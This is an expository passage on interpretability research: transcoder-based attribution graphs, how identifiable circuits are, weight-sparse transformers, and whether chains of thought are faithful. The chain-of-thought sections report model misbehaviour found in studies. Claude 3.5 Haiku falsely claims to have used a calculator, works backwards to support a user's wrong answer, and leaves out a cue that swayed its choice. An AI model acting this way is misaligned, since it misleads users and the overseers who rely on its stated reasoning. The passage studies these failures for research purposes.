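Each layer of a transformer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a block of neurons, which transforms the information at each token. Both read from the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token, and add their results to it. Ameisen and colleagues left the attention steps unchanged and trained a transcoder to replace the blocks of neurons. A transcoder is trained to produce the same output as a block of neurons from the same input, using far more units, of which only a few are active at a time. Unlike a sparse autoencoder,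 which reconstructs the activations at one point, a transcoder approximates a step of the computation.

The units of the transcoder are called features. In this design each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the neuron block there and in every later layer. If x_m is the residual stream at layer m and E_m is a learned matrix, the activations of the features at that layer are

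a_m = JumpReLU(E_m·x_m),

where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The transcoder's estimate of the neuron block's output at layer n adds up the contributions of features from that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ_n = D_1→n·a_1 + D_2→n·a_2 + … + D_n→n·a_n.

Training adjusts the matrices E and D to reduce the squared difference between this estimate and the true output, summed over layers, plus a penalty for active features. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the tokens it promotes.

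The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on an average token. Its estimates missed the true outputs by about 11.5% on a normalised measure of error. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token, and its error on the same measure was about 21.7%.

The replacement model is the original model with its neuron blocks swapped for the transcoder. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on about half of the test prompts. The test was fairly demanding, since Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. Small errors also build up, because each layer of the replacement receives input that earlier layers have distorted.

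A model that agrees with the original half the time is a poor guide to any particular answer. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model with two further changes. They add an error term equal to the difference between the transcoder's output and the neurons' output on that prompt. They also use fixed values from the original model for the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and for the divisors that rescale its activations. These changes make the local model's output identical to the original's.

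That agreement is true by construction and doesn't extend to other prompts. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses a similar method, notes that the error terms are specific to one input. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere. The gradient used to make a saliency map has the same limitation.

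Fixing the attention patterns and divisors has another purpose. It makes the direct effect of one feature on another a simple product,

A(s→t) = a_s·w(s→t),

where a_s is the activation of feature s and w(s→t) is a weight that stays constant for that prompt. The input to any feature, before its threshold applies, is the sum of the effects that reach it. Researchers can therefore draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the candidate outputs, and its arrows are these direct effects.

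Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues convert the effects into shares, so that the arrows into each node add up to 1, and put the shares in a matrix A. The sum A + A² + A³ + … gives the influence of each node on every other along paths of any length. Keeping only the nodes with the most influence on the output typically removes nine tenths of the nodes while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers group features with similar roles by hand and treat each group as one unit.

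### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

One of their graphs explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate features for the combination "6 + 9", which promote sums ending in 5. Meanwhile, features for the approximate size of the two numbers promote sums near 92. Together, these paths produce the answer 95, which ends in 5 and is near 92.

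To test this account, Ameisen and colleagues intervened on Haiku itself. They changed the contribution of chosen features to the neuron blocks' outputs over a range of layers, then let the rest of the original model run. When they reversed the sign of the "ends in 6" features, the last-digit path collapsed and the path for approximate size stayed mostly intact. The model confidently answered 98, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same logic, reversing the "ends in 9" features should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from the exact digits.

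They also ran a broader check on 20 prompts with the 18-layer model, removing each feature in turn and recording the effect on later features. The rank correlation between the influence shown in the graph and the effect in the original model was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two rankings of feature pairs were identical.

These results are good evidence, but the tests are easier to pass than they look. Ameisen and colleagues explain that a test is almost certain to confirm direct arrows, because the researchers hold the original model's attention patterns fixed during the test as well. Suppose the graph has feature A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting a word. Suppressing A lowers B almost automatically, so the informative result is the effect on C and the word. The researchers also usually suppress whole groups of features, choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect,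 and often have to push a feature well below zero to change the output. A successful test therefore supports the rough path but doesn't confirm the strength of each arrow.

Ameisen and colleagues compared all the effects of a disturbance in the local replacement model with its effects in the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew significantly from layer to layer.

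### What the graphs leave out

The error terms show how much of the computation the transcoder failed to capture. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with a replacement score, the share of influence on the output that runs from the prompt through features instead of starting at an error term. The score for one example graph was 0.61, so 39% of the influence started at error terms. A more lenient measure, which gives partial credit for each step that features explain, was 0.80. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the replacement score on the same prompt was 0.37.

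An error term has no arrows leading into it, so a researcher who reaches one can't trace the path further. In one case, someone used scrambled spelling to ask Haiku for malware, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the graph could not show where the refusal came from.

Attention causes a different kind of gap. Haiku picked option B, 1945, when asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended. The graph traced this choice to a feature active on the correct option, but it couldn't show how the model identified that option as correct. That step depended on the model's attention patterns, which the method takes as given.

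The transcoder can also change the computation by simplifying it. On a prompt asking for the country that goes with Copenhagen, the graph from separate transcoders contained a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features activating one another. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this path with features in the first layer. That made the graph much easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model repeats the step, their graph misrepresents it.

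Anthropic's researchers estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were among the successes. All of these measurements date from March 2025. Anthropic has since released open-source circuit-tracing tools, and other researchers have applied the method to more models, but the method still takes a lot of human work. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which traces how Gemma-3-4b-it handles images and text, human experts derive the final circuit from the graph.

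### Is this the second model that Rudin objected to?

The replacement model is a second model that researchers train to imitate the original, and on its own it is open to Rudin's objection. The two models disagree on about half of the test prompts, and a closer imitation would not answer the objection. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a transcoder with no error on its training data could still have learned a different function, which would show up on unusual inputs.

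A transcoder has fewer ways to be wrong than the imitations Rudin had in mind. A model that predicts rearrest from race only has to match the final predictions of the model it explains, while a transcoder has to match the output of the neurons at every layer. It therefore can't easily get the right answer through an unrelated computation.

The more important difference is that researchers test a circuit explanation on the original model. Rudin's race-based explanation would fail such a test, because changing only a prisoner's recorded race would not change the original model's prediction. The account of how the model adds 36 and 59 could have failed a similar test, but suppressing the "ends in 6" features changed the last digit without ruining the whole sum.

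Intervention experiments address Rudin's objection for the claims that researchers test, at the level of detail at which they test them. They provide little evidence about the thousands of arrows that nobody checks, effects that work through attention, or other prompts. Error terms partly reduce her worry that users can't tell when an explanation is wrong, because they measure how much of the neurons' outputs the transcoder failed to reproduce on each prompt. A researcher looking at the graph for the scrambled malware request can see that it explains very little. But error terms would not expose a transcoder that reproduced those outputs by a different mechanism, as may have happened with Copenhagen.

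A circuit traced this way is best described as a hypothesis about the original model, derived from a substitute and partly confirmed on the original.

### One small network, 85 circuits

Intervention can confirm an explanation only if wrong explanations would fail the test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, meaning that the usual tests rule out all but one. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. They used networks small enough to list every possible circuit.

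Méloux and colleagues' main example is a neural network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They looked for explanations in two ways, each following a common research strategy.

- Starting from the network, they ran every possible circuit on its own, with everything else deleted. They found 85 circuits that computed the function without error. For each one, they then looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR, so that the gates always agreed with the neurons' activations. On average a circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations, which makes 45,543 in total.
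- Starting from an algorithm, they took two different ways of building "exclusive or" from simpler gates. They searched for groups of neurons that behaved like the intermediate gates, testing each group by swapping in activations from other inputs. Both algorithms passed the test perfectly, and between them they fitted the network in 159 places.

The pattern held in other networks trained on a range of logic gates. No network had exactly one explanation, and the median number found by the circuit-first method rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

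Some of these alternatives come from redundancy in the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simple example in which two internal nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the behaviour perfectly, and so does one containing only B. The two circuits are the same size, so a preference for smaller circuits doesn't help to choose between them, but intervening on one node at a time can test them. If the input is 1 and A is set to 0 in the full network, B still carries the signal and the output stays 1, whereas the circuit with only A predicts 0. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts the result of every intervention correctly.

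Better tests can therefore remove some false explanations, but they didn't remove all of them in the experiment by Méloux and colleagues, where the 159 placements had already scored perfectly on an intervention test. However, a function with two binary inputs has only four cases, so there are few ways for an explanation to fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several functions at once, the number of explanations fell as they added functions, up to about four. This suggests that richer behaviour reduces the number of possible explanations, though it may not reduce it enough. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

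Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the model. They note that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. For researchers who do want a single explanation, they recommend stricter criteria that also account for the parts a circuit leaves out. They doubt that simplicity is an adequate criterion, since it seems odd to reject a completely different explanation because it has one more node.

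*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial reply from five real language models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers studied a copying task. Given "A B C D … A B C", the model has to continue with D. They ran an automated circuit search separately on common and rare tokens and repeated each search three times, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits differed in structure, but connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others. In every model above the smallest size, a core of connections shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of several interchangeable sets of connections that carry out the same computation. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small networks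 to follow two separate rules with different components, and the tests distinguished the two.

That result has not held generally so far. If it did, the lack of unique wiring would be less serious than it sounds, because the alternative circuits would agree on the mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also finds that reasonable choices in the analysis lead to different circuits, but its circuits are not interchangeable in function. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in pre-trained language models and finds that alternative circuits are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident.

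These findings apply equally to circuits read directly from a model and those traced in a replacement. A circuit that passes the usual tests shows that the network can perform the task with those parts. Calling it *the* mechanism requires more evidence, such as interventions on the parts left out and agreement across repeated searches. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that keeping every outgoing connection of the selected parts, a common shortcut in testing, can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

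### Training a network to have readable circuits

Researchers can also change the network instead of improving the explanation. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI object that circuits traced through learned features may partly reflect the abstractions researchers chose. They instead train a language model whose own parts are easy to follow. This approach passes the design test that ordinary circuit analysis fails.

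They trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. Training starts with a full network. After each step, they keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training goes on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, so the network has less opportunity to spread a concept over many neurons.

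Gao, Rajaram and colleagues compared these models with ordinary dense ones on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For every task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the error below a set level when everything outside it was frozen at its average activation. When the sparse and dense models predicted code equally well overall, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. Deleting the circuit while keeping the rest of the network severely damaged performance, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

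One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer produces one signal that marks the position of an opening quote and another that is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the quote and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The analysis uses no replacement model, and the whole circuit fits in one diagram.

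A second circuit computes how deeply a Python list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues reasoned that a long list should dilute this average and make the model underestimate the depth, and the full model did fail in this way. Long lists also caused the same failure in dense models of similar ability. Predicting a new failure is stronger evidence than reproducing known outputs, although the failure would also fit any other explanation that involves the same average.

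Even these models are only partly interpretable. The components in the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and components omitted from the simplified account add another 1,217. Some nodes are still involved in several concepts. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day to work out. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models.

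Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. At a given size, sparser models have circuits that are easier to interpret, but they perform worse. Larger models ease this trade-off, but Gao, Rajaram and colleagues have not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. The trade-off between interpretability and performance, which Rudin calls a myth, therefore exists at least for this way of building language models.

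### Other ways to build a readable language model

Removing weights is one of several approaches. In their survey of intrinsic interpretability, Gao, Meng and colleagues sort language model designs into five families, though a single model can belong to more than one.

| Family | What the designers constrain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Functional transparency | The operations, so that each has a clear mathematical meaning | Less expressive power and slower training |
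| Concept alignment | The internal variables, so that they stand for human concepts | Limits on what the model can represent, or a need for extra labels |
| Representational decomposability | The internal space, so that different kinds of information stay apart | Hard to enforce without supervision or a loss of flexibility |
| Explicit modularization | The structure, so that a router sends each input to particular modules | More complicated training and coordination |
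| Latent sparsity induction | The activity, so that the model learns to suppress pathways it does not need | Unstable training, and weaker performance if the limits are too strict |

The weight-sparse models fit best in the last family. The Backpack language model is an example of representational decomposability. It gives each word several fixed vectors for its different senses and makes its predictions from a weighted sum of those vectors.

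The main design in the concept alignment family is the concept bottleneck model. It first scores its input on a list of named concepts, which for a restaurant review might include good food and slow service. It then predicts from those scores alone, so a person who reads them sees all the information that the final step used. The weakness is that the listed concepts may not capture all the useful information in the input.

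CB-LLM, by Sun and colleagues, adapts this design to large language models. It adds a second path, z, for information that has no named concept, so that y = f(c, z). If z also carried information about the named concepts, the model might not use the readable scores in c. Sun and colleagues therefore use adversarial training to remove that information from z, and they train the model to rely on c as much as possible. Gao, Meng and colleagues count such hybrids as intrinsic, but acknowledge that the hybrids' explanations match their computation less closely in exchange for greater capability.

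The unnamed path resembles the error terms in a local replacement model. Both hold whatever the readable units fail to express, and when either contributes a lot, the readable units explain little. However, the unnamed path is part of the model and contributes to every prediction, whereas researchers calculate an error term for a single prompt. An intrinsic design can therefore leave much of a particular answer unexplained, even though its readable components take part in the computation.

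Some of these designs also begin with a finished model. To build the B-cos language models described in the survey, researchers change the form of a pre-trained model's operations and train it further, so that its explanations more faithfully reflect the evidence it uses. This interpretability counts as built in under the design test, even though it is added after the original training.

### The same analysis on both kinds of model

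The OpenAI experiment separates the method of analysis from the kind of model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues ran the same circuit search on ordinary dense models and on sparse models designed to be understood. The sparse models gave much smaller circuits. But a nurse can read the stroke rules directly, whereas understanding a weight-sparse transformer still takes a separate tool. The sparse models are therefore intrinsic by design, but explanations of their particular behaviours are post-hoc because researchers have to find and interpret the circuits after training.

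Gao, Rajaram and colleagues also tried to explain a dense model with a sparse one. They trained the sparse model together with a set of "bridges", which translate activations between the two networks before each attention step and each block of neurons. In part of the training, they ran a hybrid that switches from one network to the other at a bridge, and trained its output to match the dense model's.

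They then found the quotation circuit in the sparse model and changed its signal for double quotes to resemble the one for single quotes. When they used a bridge to apply this change to the dense model, that model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect in the expected direction. They call these results preliminary, and tests of two hand-picked features on simple tasks can't show that the two networks work alike in general.

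The sparse network, when connected to the dense model by bridges, serves the same purpose as the transcoder in *Circuit Tracing*. Its quotation circuit describes the mechanism of the model in use if the sparse model is completing the code, but describes a substitute if the dense model is. In the second case, the circuit's value as an explanation depends on how well changes made through the bridges predict what the dense model will do. Researchers can carry out the same circuit analysis in both cases, so knowing that they used it isn't enough to tell whether the model was built to be understood.

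## Is a chain of thought part of the computation or a report on it?

A circuit exists in a network whether or not anybody describes it, but a chain of thought is already in words, which the model takes as input while it produces its answer. A sentence in the chain can therefore be a step in the computation, an account of it, or both, and a reader with only the transcript often can't tell which.

### How writing extends the computation

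A transformer sends every token through the same fixed stack of layers. Attention lets the network use what it has computed for earlier tokens, but information only moves up the stack or across to later tokens. What the top layer computes for one token can reach the bottom layer for the next only through the token that the model picks, adds to the text and reads back in.

Suppose a model has 50 layers. If it answers immediately, its reasoning can pass through at most 50 layers in sequence. If it writes 99 tokens first, its reasoning can pass through 5,000. But each token passes on only a little information to the next step. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, one token carries about 17 bits, whereas the activations that produced it consist of thousands of numbers.

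Complexity theory can help identify which problems need such length. In this field, circuits are networks of simple operations, not the circuits that interpretability researchers look for. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of operations in which each needs the previous one's output. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) summarises proofs that a transformer answering at once can do no more than a circuit whose depth stays constant or grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Under widely believed conjectures, such circuits can't solve some problems that an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time, such as planning a series of actions whose results are partly random.

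Merrill and Sabharwal proved that written steps relax this limit, letting transformers solve problems that constant-depth circuits cannot. An idealised transformer can solve any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time if it writes a number of steps polynomial in the input's length. Garcia (2026) points out in *The Last Word Often Wins* that such a proof shows what chains make possible but leaves open whether a real model's chain carries out the computation.

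Results of this kind can also be very remote from practice. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) discusses a theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu about tasks whose depth matches a model's number of layers, L. If the model has H attention heads per layer, each of dimension d, and p bits of precision, it must fail at such a task without written steps when

H·d·p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

where n is the length of the input. For a single layer with 32 heads of dimension 128 and 16 bits, the left side is 65,536, so the theorem applies only to inputs of at least 2^256 tokens. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* accordingly treats it as motivation and not as a prediction.

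Brown-Cohen and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, calculate something closer to real models. They define opaque serial depth as the longest run of simple operations between one readable point and the next, and they count tokens as readable. Operations that can happen at the same time count once. Adding four numbers takes two rounds, for example, because the network can add them in pairs and then add the two results. A tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output has a depth of at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. For Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, the limit is

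4,370 + 8·log₂T,

where T is the number of tokens. That comes to 4,490 at the longest text the model accepts. The largest Gemma 3 model has a limit of 11,662.

Any reasoning that needs more sequential operations than this has to pass through the text. But several thousand operations leave room for a lot of reasoning that never appears in the text, and nobody knows how many a given exam question requires. The bound therefore can't show that a particular answer needed its chain of thought.

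The answer also depends on which tokens count as readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a stricter standard based on the model's history. The model must have learned to produce the tokens by imitating human-understandable material, and its builders must not have added other kinds of output or changed how it interprets the tokens. Tokens that meet this standard still count as readable after ordinary later training, even if that training makes the chain illegible. The measure therefore limits how much can go unwritten, but doesn't guarantee that people can read what is written. Across open-weight models, depth by this standard mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly. Sheffield and colleagues also report that OpenAI's chief scientist said the computation graphs of the company's current frontier models,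 including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's in depth. Architectures that reason without text would increase depth sharply.

### The probability of an answer, chain by chain

For a question q, a model that reasons before answering samples a chain c and then an answer a. The probability of the answer is therefore a sum over all the chains it might write:

P(a | q) = Σ_c P(c | q) × P(a | q, c).

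*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives the same decomposition as an integral. P(c | q) is the probability that the model writes chain c given question q, and P(a | q, c) is the probability that it gives answer a given q and c.

Take the question whether 391 is prime. It isn't, because 17 × 23 = 391. Imagine a model that writes one of two chains: with probability 0.8 it finds the factors, and with probability 0.2 it misses them. After the good chain it answers "no" with probability 0.95, and after the bad one with probability 0.10. Then

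P(no) = 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78.

Now imagine another model that writes the same two chains just as often but half remembers the answer from its training. It answers "no" with probability 0.78 after either chain, so

P(no) = 0.8 × 0.78 + 0.2 × 0.78 = 0.78.

Both models write the same texts and are right equally often, but only the model without the memory depends on its chain. A researcher can detect this difference by replacing the good chain with the bad one, which lowers the probability of "no" from 0.95 to 0.10 in the model without the memory but doesn't change it in the model with the memory. The swap is legitimate because a transformer's activations depend only on the text it reads, regardless of who wrote it. Still, a model's reaction to a text it would never have written may not reliably show how it ordinarily behaves.

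Such a swap only tests P(a | q, c). It doesn't show why the model writes the chains it does. A model could settle on an answer, write a chain that leads to it and then follow the chain. Its final answer would then depend on the chain, even though it wrote the chain to fit an answer it had already chosen.

### Three kinds of text that people call the model's reasoning

Much of the argument about whether chains of thought are post-hoc comes from treating three things as one.

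- **A chain the answer needs.** Without this text, or with different text in its place, the model would probably answer differently.
- **A chain for a settled answer.** The model writes it before the answer appears, but the answer would be the same whatever the chain contained.
- **An after-the-fact self-explanation.** Somebody asks the model why it gave an answer that is already on the page.

Emmons and colleagues (2025) distinguish chain of thought as computation from chain of thought as rationalisation. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) uses the same terms and describes rationalisation as plausible reasoning that has no causal role in the decision. It also cautions that showing a model relies on its chain doesn't prove it relies on nothing else.

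In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) distinguish two meanings of faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects how the model reached its decision. It has causal faithfulness if, in addition, the prediction depends on the written reasoning. A self-explanation written after the answer can't be causally faithful, because it can't affect the answer, but it can still accurately describe what did.

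An experiment by Siegel and colleagues suggests that having a model explain before it answers isn't enough to make the explanation more informative. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs into questions and calculated the correlation between how far each word shifted the model's predictions and whether the explanation mentioned it. For Llama 2 70B, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was 0.41 when the model explained afterwards and 0.30 when it explained first. On a common-sense task, it was 0.17 when the model explained afterwards and 0.24 when it explained first. Neither order consistently did better, though the measure is narrow because it only checks whether single words appear.

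### Cutting chains short and planting mistakes

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) tried to measure how often a model's chain of thought comes too late to affect its answer. They call reasoning post-hoc if the model produces it after its conclusion "has already been guaranteed". Søgaard's two meanings of "after" are after training and after the output. This definition adds a third, after the output is settled.

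"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, using 100 chains of thought per question, typically about four sentences long. The truncation test cut each chain off after every sentence in turn and asked for an immediate answer. The mistake test replaced one sentence with an erroneous version, let the model continue the chain from there, and then asked for the answer. In one question, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those own at least four, and the model must work out what share of the population owns at least four. The original chain reached the correct 7.2%. When 24% was changed to 20%, the new chain reached 6%, which wasn't among the options, and the model picked 4.67%.

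The results varied greatly by task. On algebra problems, the chain changed the final answer more than 60% of the time, while on three sets of school science questions it did so less than 10% of the time. How much the answers depended on the chain had little to do with how much the chain improved accuracy. For example, on a set of logic questions, the chain raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the model's answers depended on it more than they did in any other task except algebra. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did, probably because the larger model could already answer more of the questions without a chain.

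Researchers have since run both tests on larger and newer models. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) forced early answers from two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and trained probes to predict the final answer from the models' activations. On easy recall questions, the probes could identify the final answer long before a monitor reading the chain could. On difficult multi-step science questions, the models did seem to be working the answer out. Backtracking and sudden insights appeared in the text almost only in responses where the probes also showed a large shift, so such passages at least partly reflect changes inside the model.

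Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a version of the mistake test on small open models. With Gemma 2 9B, a planted mistake led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic problems, 22.3% on a broad knowledge test and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. When they planted only numerical errors, the rate still rose from 3.9% on the school problems to 64.5% on harder multi-step arithmetic, so the type of mistake doesn't explain the difference. A model trained on the output of a reasoning model followed mistakes less often on every test.

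Jia and Mu infer that on easy questions the model ignores its reasoning. That goes further than the data, since a model can also reach the right answer despite a planted mistake by reading the mistake and correcting it. They used a second model to judge which had happened, but the share of cases it counted as ignoring the mistake ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on its instructions. The model being tested also keeps writing after the mistake. If it recalculates there, the answer may well have depended on the chain, even though it didn't depend on the damaged step.

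Garcia found the opposite problem, that a changed answer can wrongly suggest the model used the reasoning. Chains for mathematics problems often end with a line that states the answer. When Garcia corrupted the last third of such chains, the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model fell by 76 percentage points. When only the answer line was removed first, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters mostly followed a wrong answer line even when all the steps above it were correct, although a 32-billion model did so only about 1% of the time. Much of what looks like dependence on reasoning can therefore be copying. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also reports that models often copy a plausible wrong value, and that cutting off the end of the chain affects them less. Garcia also found that fewer than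 5% of answers were fixed early while the model was writing, so a model that copies from a finished chain may still have needed to write one.

Another weakness of truncation is that it removes information as well as reasoning. In *CRoS* (2026), models rewarded when truncation changed their answers learned to write chains of about 350 tokens instead of 1,890, and these chains often failed to derive the answer. Results for one model also generalize poorly to others. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) planted mistakes in a task where a model must weigh retrieved documents against its existing knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%, while that of three Claude models hardly changed. These are single estimates without significance tests.

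These doubts don't undermine the finding that models depend more on their chains of thought when a question is hard for them, which agrees with the theory. So one model can need its chain to reach an answer that another model, given the same prompt, has already computed before writing its chain.

### Where a written step comes from

To learn why a model wrote a step, researchers have to look at the computation that produced it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used attribution graphs to trace single steps in chains of thought written by Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model had to multiply a value by 5 and round down. In three of their cases, the written steps look alike.

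When the value was the square root of 0.64, the graph showed the model working from the square root of 64, and the step it wrote, 0.8, came from that calculation. When the value was the cosine of 23,423, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. The model had apparently invented the number. In the last case, the user asked about the same cosine and said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The graph showed the model working backwards from the user's 4 to write an intermediate value that would give 4 when multiplied by 5. The cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3.

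Tests that truncate the chain or plant mistakes in it can miss the backward case. The final answer follows from the written step, since 5 × 0.8 = 4, so changing that step might well change the answer. The chain would then appear to be part of the computation, even though the model had chosen its content to fit a conclusion it already had. Jia and Mu acknowledge this gap and claim only to test whether the answer depends on the chain. They regard tracing as more conclusive but hard to apply beyond small case studies. Failing to find a calculation in a graph is also weaker evidence than finding one, because these graphs leave out so much.

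Some larger-scale evidence suggests that decisions can come before the text. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a simple probe to predict whether a reasoning model would call an external tool. In some cases it succeeded before the model had written any reasoning. When they pushed the activations towards the opposite decision, the behaviour flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the model often justified the new decision in its chain of thought instead of resisting it. But a predictable decision isn't necessarily final, because a model may lean strongly one way and still change its decision if its reasoning turns up something unexpected.

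Even a faithful chain of thought leaves out how the model got each step. In one of the sums Lanham and colleagues collected, the model wrote "1164 + 64 = 1228" on its way to an answer. The line records the inputs and the result, but the addition happened inside the network. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue more generally that a readable token shows part of the computation's state at one moment, not the algorithm. They add that chains often lay out the reasoning anyway, because models learned from text in which people wrote out their reasoning.

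### Asking the model afterwards

A model's later account of a computation can differ from the computation itself, as it did when Haiku added 36 and 59. The attribution graph for that sum showed Haiku combining a path for the last digit with a path for the approximate size, with nothing like carrying in the traced paths. But when Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the method that schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

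Haiku learned to explain addition from texts in which people describe carrying, and it learned to add in a different way, so it needn't have concealed anything. It produced the answer without writing any steps, and the explanation came from a separate run of the network. The case therefore doesn't count against chains of thought in general. If Haiku had written out the carrying steps before the answer, those steps could have been part of how it reached the answer.

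That separate run might still use what drove the original decision. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) tests this with a cause known in advance. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that an expert had favoured one of the options, always a wrong one. With this sentence, three small models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked afterwards why they had chosen it, three of the four models tested mentioned the expert less than 2% of the time, and the fourth did so 6.4% of the time.

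The network might have used the expert's opinion without mentioning it in the explanation, so Eftekharizadeh intervened on the activations in three ways. Each intervention had a control that removed the identity of the option the expert had named.

The most instructive failure came from Llama 3.2 3B. A set of directions fitted to its activations could recover almost perfectly which option the expert had named. Erasing the relevant direction shifted the start of the explanation slightly but measurably, and more than erasing a random direction of similar shape did. This would normally count as evidence that the explanation uses the information, but when Eftekharizadeh repeated the fitting with scrambled option labels, the resulting direction produced 61% to 76% of the same effect. Another method copied activations from the moment of decision into the explanation. This shifted the explanation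 by 0.194 with the original expert opinion and by 0.189 with a different one, so nearly all of the effect came from disturbing the activations, whichever opinion they carried.

A fourth model, Llama 3.2 1B, met the standard on one measure, but the edit along the direction under test was about three times as large as the edit along one control direction and twelve times as large as the edit along the other. Eftekharizadeh concludes that causal access is "not established", but adds that it hasn't been ruled out. All four models are small, and other routes through the network remain untested.

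Even if the model's explanation did mention the expert, that would not by itself show that the model had access to what happened during its decision. The expert's sentence is still in the text when the model explains itself, so the model could mention the expert just by rereading the question.

### Dots and propositions

A chain of thought might also help a model regardless of what the words mean, because each extra token lets the network do more computation before it answers. Lanham and colleagues tested this by replacing chains with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest real chain. Accuracy didn't improve on any task and fell slightly on some. Rewording the chains also made little difference, so their phrasing doesn't seem to have carried useful information beyond what the words mean.

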